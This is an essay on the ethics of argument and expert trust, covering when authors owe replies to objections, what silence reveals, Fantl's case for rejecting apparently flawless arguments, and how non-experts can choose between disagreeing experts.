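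In a commentary on their paper, Marcelo Dascal objects that some debates are contests, and a person who wants to beat an opponent has no reason to tell him how to defend himself. He is right about the contestants, but an audience that wants to know what is in the tube gains from Wilma's explanation whatever her motives are.

Johnson thinks an arguer owes no answer to an objection until the critic has backed it with reasoning, whereas van Laar and Krabbe think a bare "Why?" is enough to call for support. The two views are compatible if we distinguish requests from objections. A critic who asks for a definition or an example is requesting part of the support that the claimant had to provide anyway, while one who says the support is no good is adding a claim and needs a reason for it.

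### May readers presume that a silent author is ignorant?

Members of LessWrong, an internet forum about rational thinking, have argued for years about whether authors must answer commenters' questions. Much of the argument concerns Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter who often asked authors to define a term or give an example. In 2020, he wrote that an author who doesn't respond to simple requests like these "should be interpreted as ignorant". He added that people without time to engage with commenters shouldn't post on a discussion forum. In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned him for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

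The best argument for Achmiz is that his questions should be easy for anyone who knows the answer. An author who describes a common phenomenon should be able to give an example, and arguably should have done so in the post. Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz, defends him in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026). Davis grants that an author may be busy or may have missed the question. But authors who can't answer are less likely to answer than authors who can, so silence is some evidence of ignorance. A rule against drawing that conclusion would require readers to believe something false.

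Davis also shows that Achmiz's view was milder than the famous sentence suggests. On the day he wrote it, Achmiz explained that someone other than the author could answer the question or link to an answer. In 2023 he wrote that people should feel free to ignore or downvote any comment they think is useless, including his. But he still thought simple requests for definitions and examples were useful, so he and an author could easily disagree about whether a particular question deserved an answer.

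Habryka's best reason is the burden on authors. He guesses that an adequate reply usually takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment. The critic can also leave at any moment without anyone minding, whereas readers notice when an author does. A hostile commenter can therefore wear down almost any author with questions, however good the author's work is. Habryka compares this to an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with requests. He adds that authors can't hear a commenter's tone of voice in text, which makes it harder to know whether a question is curious or accusatory. An author who assumes curiosity may spend hours trying to help before realizing that he was expected to defend himself.

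One LessWrong author thinks the common advice that writers can just ignore a comment is a little naive, because some onlookers will always take silence as an admission of defeat. The same author points out that a critic who doesn't want silence read that way can easily prevent it, for instance by saying that no reply is necessary.

Davis replies that asking a question naturally takes less effort than answering it, because checking something is easier than producing it. He thinks honest authors should be glad to learn of their mistakes, and that readers can downvote bad questions. He also points out that famous authors attract the most critics, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. This works if readers can tell good questions from bad ones, but non-experts often can't. Habryka suspects that after a few replies only moderators and a few devoted regulars still vote, although he hasn't looked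 at the voting data.

It isn't clear how many authors the questions drove away. Duncan Sabien, a prominent author on the site, said in 2023 that he had withheld a post because of Achmiz. Habryka also named the blogger Scott Alexander, who told Davis that he couldn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz but trusted Habryka's account of their conversations.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for people trying to do good effectively, advises authors that they need not reply to comments. The best case for this advice is that some people have an hour to write something useful but not ten hours to defend it, and would not post at all if they had to do both.

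### How much does silence show?

Davis is right that silence is evidence, but he doesn't say how strong it is. That depends on how likely the author would have been to reply to a weak objection and how likely to reply to a sound one.

Suppose a speaker at a seminar answers 90 percent of weak objections but only 40 percent of sound ones. He is then six times as likely to be silent after a sound objection as after a weak one. If a listener can't judge an objection herself but knows that about one in five at such seminars is sound, his silence raises the odds that this one is sound from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60 percent.

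Suppose that a well-known author receives hundreds of comments and answers 2 percent of the weak objections and 1 percent of the sound ones. He is silent after 98 percent of the weak objections and 99 percent of the sound ones, so silence is only about 1.01 times as likely after a sound objection. A reader who thought an objection had a 20 percent chance of being sound should stay at about 20 percent. The author is as evasive as many speakers, in the sense that he is half as likely to answer a sound objection as a weak one, but readers can learn almost nothing from his silence because he rarely answers any objection.

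A reader learns more from his rare replies. He is twice as likely to reply if the objection is weak, so a reply halves the odds that the objection is sound. The reader's estimate of the chance that it is sound falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent, even if she can't understand the reply.

The same arithmetic applies to Achmiz's requests for examples. If authors who have an example supply it 70 percent of the time, and authors who don't have one never do, silence multiplies the odds that the author has none by 3.3. If authors who have one supply it only 2 percent of the time, silence multiplies those odds by only 1.02. Achmiz's rule would become more accurate if authors obeyed it, because only those who couldn't answer would stay silent. Where most authors don't obey it, readers who follow the rule will mistake many competent people for ignorant ones.

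A reader rarely knows these percentages, but she can look at how an author treats other comments. If he thanked nine people for their compliments that afternoon but skipped the one specific objection, he probably saw the objection, and his silence is more like the speaker's. If he hasn't replied to anyone in a year, his silence means almost nothing.

A non-expert can also ask whether anyone besides the original claimant has answered the objection. If five specialists publicly support a claim, each might have a 30 percent chance of answering a weak objection and a 5 percent chance of answering a sound one. If they act independently, all five will be silent about 17 percent of the time when the objection is weak and 77 percent of the time when it is sound. Their collective silence is therefore about 4.6 times as likely when the objection is sound, while the silence of any one of them is less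 than 1.4 times as likely. A non-expert can thus learn more from the silence of everyone who could have defended a claim than from the silence of the person who first made it.

Even strong evidence that an objection is sound may undermine only the argument it attacks, and the conclusion could still be true. Windsor might be clean even if the senator had to give up every premise he offered.

### Conditions for owing a reply

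An author can owe a reply even when his silence proves little, because the duty depends on what he has asked of other people. A reasonable first attempt is that a claimant owes a reply when four conditions hold:

- she asks others to accept her claim or act on it
- the objection is specific and would defeat the claim, or her argument for it, if it were sound
- nobody has answered it already
- a competent person presses it

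Searle owed Cohen a reply because he wanted other philosophers to accept his theory, and Cohen, a competent philosopher, had argued in detail that its central idea was empty. The doctors who kept treating ulcers as a problem of stomach acid also owed Marshall and Warren an answer, because they were asking patients to take drugs based on that theory. The pianist Edward Steuermann owed nothing to the man who called him a liar, since he wasn't asking the man to do anything.

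Under the first condition, the duty to answer depends on how much the claimant wants from others. Someone who posts a half-formed idea and labels it as one is asking only for readers' interest. A company that wants people to take its drug is asking for much more, so it owes fuller answers. The condition also lets any claimant end the duty by withdrawing the claim, since, as Johnson says, the duty binds people only while they want to remain part of the discussion. But the company can't withdraw its claim in front of a critic and go on selling the drug.

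The second condition fails if we apply it to objections one at a time. Suppose a historian's book has forty wrong dates, none of which matters to its thesis. He could dismiss each correction as trivial. But someone who gets forty dates wrong has probably made mistakes in places that readers can't check, so together the errors support a specific and serious objection, that he is careless. He owes an answer to that objection, but he doesn't have to answer each correction separately.

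A claimant must answer a request for clarification if the claim would fail without an answer. Asking what a word means isn't an objection and can't defeat a claim, but if the whole claim depends on the word and nobody can say what it means, there is no claim to accept. Claimants don't have to answer questions about side issues, even good ones.

The third condition prevents critics from winning by repeating an objection. In van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory, a speaker who has successfully defended a position against someone doesn't have to defend it to that person again unless something has changed. It shouldn't matter who gave the answer or where. But claimants and critics often disagree about whether an earlier reply succeeded, as happened with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. The claimant should then say exactly where the answer is,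 and the critic should say what it leaves out. If the critic does, she has made a new objection, and the claimant owes her a reply.

The fourth condition, competence, is the hardest to defend. It is meant to save claimants' time, since most objections to technical claims from people without training rest on a misunderstanding. But suppose a retired bookkeeper who knows no medicine notices that a medical trial reports more recoveries in one group than the group had patients. She is plainly right to ask about it, and because anyone can check the numbers in a minute, her lack of training gives the researchers no reason to ignore her. An objector's competence matters only when the objection would take a lot of work to check.

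A claimant sometimes owes an answer to an objection that no critic has pressed in public. Russell knew of Wittgenstein's criticism and knew it was serious, whether or not his readers did. A claimant who sees a fatal difficulty in her own work is herself a competent objector, and she owes her audience at least an admission of it. This matters most to non-experts, who could not have raised the objection themselves.

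The claimant owes each of these duties to the audience, since she is asking them to believe her. So she must give a reply that a fair-minded person who understood the objection would accept, even if the critic can't be persuaded. Johnson's tests are useful here. She must state the objection accurately, answer it well, and not ignore a stronger one.

### Floods, delegates and standing replies

More objections may meet these conditions than anyone could answer. In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, Johnson (2001) argues that an arguer in this position should still answer some of them, and not only the ones she knows she can beat. Nor should she choose by interest alone, since a boring criticism may be the one that matters. He thinks she should prioritize objections by their power to undermine her argument, starting with detailed criticisms of the argument itself and leaving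 friendly comments until last.

This greatly reduces the work. Suppose a claimant receives 200 critical comments that each took five minutes to write and, by Habryka's ratio, each need a 25-minute reply. Answering them all would take 83 hours. If the comments contain twelve different objections, and only three would defeat the claim, she could spend three hours on each of those three and finish in nine.

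A critic with thirty objections can help by saying which one would change her mind if the claimant answered it. This takes her a minute and is a small extension of what van Laar and Krabbe ask of critics. If she refuses to choose and then complains that 29 of her objections went unanswered, the claimant has a good excuse for not answering them.

Floods of objections also make silence weaker evidence that an objection is sound, so a critic who asks a hundred questions to expose an author's ignorance makes that ignorance harder to detect. If the seminar speaker faces so many objections that he answers each kind at a tenth of his earlier rate, he will answer 9 percent of the weak ones and 4 percent of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio of his silence then falls from 6 to about 1.05.

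A claimant can also let other people reply, or write one answer and refer everyone to it. A health agency that recommends a vaccine can't write to each person who asks whether it causes autism, but it can publish a page explaining what the studies found. A reply's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reply from someone else still helps an audience that wants to know if the objection is sound. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular author understands his own subject, since a knowledgeable friend could have supplied the answer.

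A claimant who relies on a standing reply should say that she endorses it, so that she can't disown it if it fails. She also has to keep it up to date. If her reply is an agency's page and a critic explains why the page doesn't cover a new study, sending him back to it doesn't answer his objection.

Sometimes a claimant has no reply yet. Johnson lists asking for time among the possible responses to an objection, along with dismissing the objection, making a small change to the argument, revising the argument and giving it up. He thinks a claimant who asks for time must eventually choose one of the others. Until then, she can keep working on the claim and even keep believing it, but she should tell the people she wants to persuade that the objection is still open.

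## May you reject an argument you cannot refute?

A claimant who has no reply to an objection can go on believing her claim while she looks for one. Hearers need the same freedom, because anyone who reads outside her own field will meet arguments that she can't answer. Suppose a friend writes this on a napkin, starting from two equal numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. *a* = *b*
2. *a*² = *ab* (multiply both sides by *a*)
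3. *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*² (subtract *b*²)
4. (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*) (factor both sides)
5. *a* + *b* = *b* (divide both sides by *a* − *b*)
6. 2*b* = *b* (since *a* equals *b*)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by *b*)

The mistake is in line 5, which divides by *a* − *b*. Since *a* and *b* are equal, that is division by zero, which is meaningless. But a reader who never finds the mistake should still reject the conclusion. She has counted things all her life and never found that two was the same as one, and she has made algebra mistakes without noticing them. An unnoticed mistake is a much better explanation of the proof on the napkin than a failure of arithmetic. She can know that one of the lines is wrong without knowing which.

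The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because she must first cover half the course, then half of what is left, and so on without end. People who could not answer him still knew that runners finish races. So it can be reasonable to reject an argument without refuting it, at least when the conclusion is absurd. But the arguments that trouble people are usually about claims that intelligent people dispute.

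### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke set out the difficulty in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in print the next year, but Kripke's own version came out only in 2011, according to the philosopher Rodrigo Borges. Suppose you know that the town library closes at eight, because you read the sign on the door last week. Then you can reason as follows:

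1. Nobody can know something false, so it is true that the library closes at eight.
2. Any evidence that it closes at another time is therefore evidence against something true, which makes it misleading.
3. You can follow this reasoning, so you know that all such evidence is misleading.
4. You should disregard evidence that you know is misleading.
5. So you should disregard any evidence, now or in the future, that the library closes at another time.

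If a librarian then tells you that the hours changed on Monday, the argument implies that you may ignore her. That conclusion is plainly wrong, and most people will reject the argument before they can say where it fails.

Harman accepts that you should disregard evidence you know is misleading, but he points out that new evidence can change what you know. Once the librarian says otherwise, you may no longer know that the library closes at eight, so you may no longer know that she is wrong. Suppose you were 98 percent sure of the closing time (odds of 49 to 1), and she is 200 times as likely to say this if the hours have changed as if they haven't. Your odds should then fall to 49 to 200, a credence of about 20 percent.

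That deals with evidence you already have, but it doesn't explain why you shouldn't protect your knowledge by avoiding new evidence, for example by refusing to talk to librarians. You should hear new evidence because people are rarely certain even of what they know. Someone with fifty beliefs, each 98 percent likely to be true, should expect one of them to be false. She can find out which only by listening to evidence against her beliefs, and she will still keep nearly all the true ones, because strong evidence against a true claim is rare. She can skip evidence that isn't worth her time given the small chance that it would correct her, such as most of the leaflets that come through her door, but skipping them gives her no extra reason to think they are wrong.

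### Fantl's defense of the closed mind

Some philosophers accept part of the paradoxical conclusion. Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people often know a controversial claim is true and should not be moved by an argument against it, even one they can't fault. By his definition, you are open-minded toward an argument only if you are willing to lower your confidence when you have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He calls such an argument "apparently flawless".

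In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) argues in three steps that you should disregard an argument if you know its conclusion is false. First, you can sometimes know a controversial claim, such as that vaccines are safe or that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy, even after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it. Second, if you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. For example, if you know a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

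Fantl and Harman both hold that one should disregard evidence one knows is misleading. Fantl adds that people often still know a claim after encountering evidence against it, and his argument depends mainly on showing this. He reasons that controversial claims attract clever people who want to show that they are false, and that these people often use methods a layperson can't judge. So for any controversial claim a layperson knows, there could easily be an argument against it in which she would find no flaw, and meeting one shouldn't surprise her much. Fantl borrows from Hume on miracles and asks which is "the greater miracle", that a well-supported belief is false or that somebody has come up with a misleading argument she can't see through. He says he encounters such arguments all the time.

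This kind of dogmatism comes from modesty. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who says that when a person can't find a flaw in an argument, the best explanation is sometimes her own limitations. Someone who accepts as sound every argument she can't answer is assuming that she would have noticed any flaw.

The number of people an argument convinces doesn't settle whether you may reject it either. Fantl imagines a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He has no idea how they got there, and they would persuade many people that he is innocent. He still knows that he did it, because his memory of doing it gives him evidence that other people lack. Fantl grants that enough evidence of his innocence could make even the murderer doubt his memory. The disputes that interest Fantl are harder, because many people on the other side would remain unconvinced even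 if they had all the believer's evidence.

### Why it can help to be an amateur

A single heads is almost no evidence that a coin favors heads, because a fair coin lands heads half the time. A thousand heads in a row would be strong evidence. Fantl applies the same reasoning to arguments, so the less surprising it would be for you to find a misleading argument flawless, the less you learn from finding an argument flawless.

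Suppose a music teacher and a statistician read a paper that pools the results of many experiments and concludes that some people have psychic powers. Both were 95 percent sure beforehand that nobody does, and neither finds a flaw in the paper. The teacher would find no flaw in 90 percent of such papers if their conclusion were true and 80 percent if it were false, so her failure to find one multiplies the odds of psychic powers by only 1.125. She should remain about 94 percent sure that nobody has them. The statistician would find no flaw in 90 percent of such papers if their conclusion were true but only 5 percent if it were false. Her failure to find one multiplies the odds by 18, so her confidence that nobody has psychic powers should drop to about 51 percent.

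One objection is that the teacher is ignoring the evidence in the paper and counting only her reaction to it. Fantl answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A man solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong. The drug happens not to affect him and his answer is right, but he can't tell, so he should still lose confidence. Similarly, the teacher can't reliably tell what the statistics support, so she can use only the fact that someone like her finds the paper convincing.

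A reader can understand every sentence of an argument and still not know enough to judge it, because she also needs to know what it leaves out. Fantl gives the example of a university that revokes an honorary degree. The university's critics list the good things the recipient has done, and every item may be true, but to judge their argument a reader has to know about the rest of the recipient's life and work. Similarly, to judge a statistical argument, she has to know which other tests the researchers could have run.

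Fantl infers from this that an author who presents the full case against her own view gives readers some of the background they need to judge her argument. If they still find no flaw in it, their failure is stronger evidence that it is sound.

### Ballantyne's objections

In a 2024 symposium on Fantl's book, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objected that an amateur should ask what an expert would do. If an expert who found the paper flawless would have to lower her confidence, the music teacher should lower hers too. It seems odd that the music teacher can keep her view because she never studied statistics.

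Fantl replies that because she knows the conclusion is false, she can presume that an expert would find the mistake. If she learns that an expert has looked and found none, she has new evidence and may no longer know that the conclusion is false. In the example, her confidence should then drop to roughly the statistician's 51 percent.

That is a good answer, and it removes most of the oddity, because the teacher gains nothing by being an amateur. She has learned almost nothing from the paper, whereas the statistician has learned something important. But the answer works only if she has good grounds to presume that an expert would find the flaw. If the paper is famous and specialists have had ten years to examine it, she could expect to have heard if it had held up. If it came out yesterday, she can rely only on how often such papers turn out to be wrong.

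Ballantyne also asks where the amateur's original knowledge comes from. Fantl thinks it can come from a claim's feeling obvious, but Ballantyne replies that amateurs have not had enough contact with the relevant facts for their sense of what is obvious to be reliable. Fantl answers that nobody needs training in ethics to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. He adds that laypeople have other sources of support, since they know without being experts that the Earth goes around the sun and that chlorophyll makes plants green.

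These last examples support Fantl's conclusion more than his explanation of it. Most people know about chlorophyll because teachers and textbooks told them, and the teachers relied on botanists. That is good testimony, and it lets an amateur dismiss a clever argument that leaves are green for some other reason. Her being an amateur explains why the argument gives her little reason to change her mind, but the knowledge she keeps comes from the botanists.

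The distinction matters because people without training are worse at judging arguments on both sides. If the music teacher had rejected psychic powers only because a skeptic's statistical paper convinced her, she would have to discount that paper too, since she would probably have found it flawless even if it were wrong. For this reason, Fantl requires her belief to rest on something she is better able to judge. Amateurs can therefore keep beliefs they got from reliable people or their own experience, but not those they got by judging technical arguments.

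Ballantyne suggests that open-mindedness might be a willingness to keep thinking about an argument, with no commitment either way about being persuaded. Fantl says that he could spend his life studying Zeno's arguments without ever worrying that nothing moves, and that it would be absurd to call this an open mind. If someone has no plan but says he might change his mind depending on the details, Fantl counts him as willing to change it. Fantl compares this person to someone who, when asked whether he would rob a bank with an open vault and an unarmed guard, says he would have to see.

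The most serious objection is that people often think they know things when they don't. A man who is wrong about vaccines will feel as sure as a woman who is right, and Fantl's principle seems to imply that he should ignore her. Fantl answers that people can misapply any true rule that has an "if" in it. For example, it is true that if a dish contains no peanuts, you can safely serve it to someone with a peanut allergy, but a cook who is mistaken about the ingredients could kill somebody by following that rule. Fantl admits that he says little in his book about how to tell whether you know something.

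The rule about peanuts is useful because the cook can read the label. Someone who wonders whether she knows that a claim is true can check only her evidence, and an argument against the claim may be part of that evidence. So when she decides what to believe, applying Fantl's principle mostly means weighing how strong her support was against how surprising it is that she can't find a flaw. Fantl is right, though, that "You haven't refuted my argument" is not enough to show that someone should be less confident. The person who says it also has to give a reason to think that the listener would have found a flaw if there were one.

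### Should you discuss it anyway?

Fantl concludes that people who know an argument is misleading should often decline to discuss it. If they discuss it with an open mind, they are offering to give up something they know. They could instead discuss it with a closed mind, to persuade the other person or an audience, but then they must either admit that nothing will change their minds, which tends to put people off, or hide this, which is deceptive.

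McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She imagines a friend who loses his job, spends months at home on social media and starts repeating the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of Satan-worshipping criminals. She would try to understand how he came to hold these ideas and help him feel secure enough to reconsider them, rather than bombard him with facts. She compares this to dealing with a friend's misplaced anger or fear, when we can keep some of our opinions to ourselves without lying.

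Fantl agrees that this can work but thinks that few people can do it well. The friend brought a list of websites and wants an answer to each point, not counseling. Fantl also thinks that keeping quiet about your intentions can be deceptive. If you ask the way to a restaurant and don't mention that you only want to see its old sign, you have done nothing wrong, because people would direct you there anyway. But the friend would be less willing to talk if he knew that you had no intention of learning from him, and that is why you don't tell him.

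Fantl's test seems right, but it rules out less than he suggests. You can be sure that there is no Satanic ring and still want to learn how your friend came to believe in it, or whether some smaller claim on his list is true. In that case you don't have to pretend to be interested, and you can tell him what you think of the main theory when he asks.

Claimants have less freedom to walk away than hearers do, because they can still owe answers to the people they want to persuade.

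### Learned helplessness

A person can also learn from experience that she is bad at judging arguments in a particular field. In the Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* when he was young. The book rewrites the history of the ancient Near East, and he found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him as well, and this went on for several more rounds.

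He got out by reading other eccentric historians. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization and a meteor strike all at once. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone offers him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

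Alexander's reasoning is the same as the music teacher's, except that he had measured how easily false theories convinced him. If five mutually exclusive theories all convince you, at least four of them are false, so finding a sixth convincing is hardly any evidence for it.

He goes too far when he says he won't admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right. His reasoning only supports keeping the confidence he had before he heard the argument, and that shouldn't have been 100 percent.

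The policy also has a drawback, which Alexander acknowledges. He says that most people should refuse to be argued into beliefs that sound weird, but what sounds weird depends on where they grew up. In some circles, "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, so the policy will keep people there from giving up astrology. It also slows the correction of mistakes that nearly everyone shares. Alexander thinks that people who never learn to refuse such arguments are more likely to become terrorists or to believe in homeopathy, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

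This makes the policy look like ordinary stubbornness, and people can use it as an excuse. But a stubborn person distrusts his own judgment only when someone disagrees with him, while the policy should apply equally to arguments he likes. Someone who says he can't evaluate climate science but shares every article that supports his view is not following Alexander's policy. Alexander also gave up his independent opinions about the Bronze Age and adopted those of the archaeologists, which a stubborn person would not do.

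Another difference is that the policy rules out only one kind of evidence, how convincing an argument sounds in a field where convincing arguments have misled the person before. He should still reconsider if the specialists change their minds, if a prediction he can check himself comes true, or if an archaeologist with no stake in the theory starts to defend it. The policy also doesn't apply in fields where he has been a good judge. The gastroenterologists who dismissed the bacterial theory of ulcers couldn't have defended themselves by saying that medical arguments always sounded convincing to them, because judging such arguments was their job.

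### Should non-experts look into it themselves?

A person who distrusts her reaction to a single argument might hope to judge better by studying the subject. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) describes experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Its first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless work.

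Ballantyne thinks an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. An outsider may lack either or both. Many experts trespass without noticing, because their questions belong to several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs takes geology, paleontology, climate science and oceanography, and few people are experts in all four. Ballantyne thinks someone who notices she is trespassing should usually acquire the missing expertise or become less confident.

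Ballantyne considers three defenses that a trespasser might offer. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which is fair if the field is astrology, but outsiders are quick to think this about fields they know little about. She might say that her own evidence is conclusive, but then she has to explain why the debate continues. Or she might say that her skills carry over, as skills sometimes do. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But those boys had learned the principle they needed. Ballantyne draws on psychological research to argue that skills often fail to carry over between fields, and that people often think theirs have when they haven't.

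Levy and Varley's *Mind the guardrails* argues that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But Levy and Varley add that trespassers must know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking seriously the opinions of people in the field and the shape of their debates. Pauling would have failed that condition despite his knowledge of chemistry.

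Ballantyne writes about researchers and leaves laypeople for another occasion. His reasoning applies more strongly to laypeople in that they usually lack both the evidence and the skills, though they are better off in seldom needing to reach their own verdict. He distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and says that people may properly investigate matters beyond their competence. Pauling's admirers could read about vitamin C and learn what the trials involved and what doctors thought of them. The danger is that a reader may feel her research entitles her to overrule the doctors.

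### What happens when people search online

Governments, charities and social media companies often advise people to check suspicious news with a search engine. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day the researchers chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and asked participants to judge whether the central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

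In the first and last experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to search before judging and compared them with the rest. In the other three, participants judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table gives the results for articles that the fact-checkers called false or misleading.

| Experiment | What people judged | Number of judgments | Rise in the share who called a false article true |
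|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Articles less than 48 hours old | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Articles less than 48 hours old | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The articles from experiment 2, at least three months later | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Articles about COVID-19, in June 2020 | 772 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Articles less than 72 hours old, with searches recorded | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The effect persisted in the third experiment, which was run after fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections.

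In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Among those searching about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 percent of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. Since the researchers didn't assign the results at random, the people who saw unreliable sites may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits the idea of a "data void", a topic on which search engines find little except low-quality pages.

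Search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9 percent of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77 percent of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries containing "engineered famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of those containing "famine" without "engineered" did.

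Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, though less consistently. In the first experiment, belief in true stories rose by 4.5 points for mainstream sources and 10.5 points for low-quality sources. So searching persuaded some people to accept accurate stories that they would have doubted because of where they appeared. It didn't make them better at telling mainstream news from falsehood. About 30 percent of the people who hadn't searched believed the false articles. If 70 percent of them believed the true mainstream ones, which is within the reported range, they were 2.3 times as likely to believe a true mainstream article as a false one. After searching, the ratio was about 2.1.

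These results are uncertain, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When Aslett and colleagues limited the analysis to false articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had judged them differently, searching still raised belief, but in two of four studies the effect on calling an article true was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also chose the articles, whereas people normally choose what to look up. But participants in the comparison groups who searched without being asked were also more likely to believe false articles. Search engines have changed since 2021, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

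The experiments tested brief advice to search, so they don't show that non-experts should stop looking things up. Some courses teach more careful methods, such as leaving an article to find out who is behind it. A reader who does this is judging the source, which she can often do better than she can judge the claim.

Low-quality sites often copy one another's stories, so a reader who finds the famine story on five sites may have found only one source. She would learn more by searching for news about food supplies in general and seeing whether reporters who don't use the phrase "engineered famine" have noticed a shortage.

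## How can a non-expert tell which expert to believe?

Looking into a claim's source instead of its content may not settle whether to believe it, because two well-qualified people can disagree. Suppose one cardiologist advises a patient to have heart surgery and another says that tablets will work just as well. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a non-expert like her can have good reason to trust one over the other. He assumes that she can't learn enough cardiology before she has to decide. She also can't judge the cardiologists the way scientists judge their colleagues, by checking how often they are right about things the scientist already knows.

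Goldman compares a patient whose two doctors disagree to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Likewise, the patient may lack the doctors' reasons for their advice but still have reason to think that one doctor's are better than the other's. Goldman thinks Hardwig, who called a layperson's trust in experts blind, gave this possibility too little attention.

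It helps a non-expert to know what an expert is. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people, and the skill to answer new questions about it. In *Experts*, Grundmann tests definitions like this one on a man called Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can immediately get the answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always right, but he is no mathematician. Grundmann concludes that experts need more evidence than most people, more skill in reasoning from it, and enough of both to be reliable. He counts the early astronomer Ptolemy as an expert for his time, although Ptolemy thought that the sun went around the Earth. He doesn't count Franz Gall, who judged people's characters from the shape of their skulls, because skull shape doesn't reveal character. So knowing more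 about a field than anyone else isn't enough to make someone an expert, since the whole field may be worthless.

Someone who only wants correct answers could rely on Max, who gets his from a mathematician friend. But if she also asked another of the mathematician's friends, she would be hearing from the same source twice.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman divides experts' statements into *esoteric* ones, which only experts can assess, and *exoteric* ones, which anyone can. A statement can change from one kind to the other. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Today most people could only guess, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a non-expert can infer that the predictor knows something she doesn't, even if she has no idea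 how the predictions are made.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the patient could use to compare her doctors: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge expertise, the doctors' interests and biases, and their track records.

### What a debate reveals

The patient usually can't judge the doctors' arguments directly, because she doesn't know whether their premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she can watch how each doctor handles the other's points. Suppose the second doctor rebuts all the surgeon's evidence, while the surgeon rebuts none of his. Goldman thinks she may reasonably take this as a sign that the second doctor knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those too.

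Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that rebuttals are also easy to fake. A good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even without a real answer, and an audience that can't follow the content wouldn't notice.

Grundmann describes a debate that the weaker expert seemed to win. In late 2018, while German cities were considering bans on diesel cars, a German society of lung specialists argued from a review of 400 papers that nitrogen oxides, gases found in diesel exhaust, harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, published a reply that 113 other people signed, most of them doctors. He argued that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within months if such small amounts were harmful.

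In January 2019, Köhler debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side, while Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and studies. The next day, the press reported that viewers were baffled. Both were professors, but Wichmann studied the effects of these gases, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never researched them. Most researchers agreed with Wichmann. Grundmann says viewers could have learned all this from Wikipedia.

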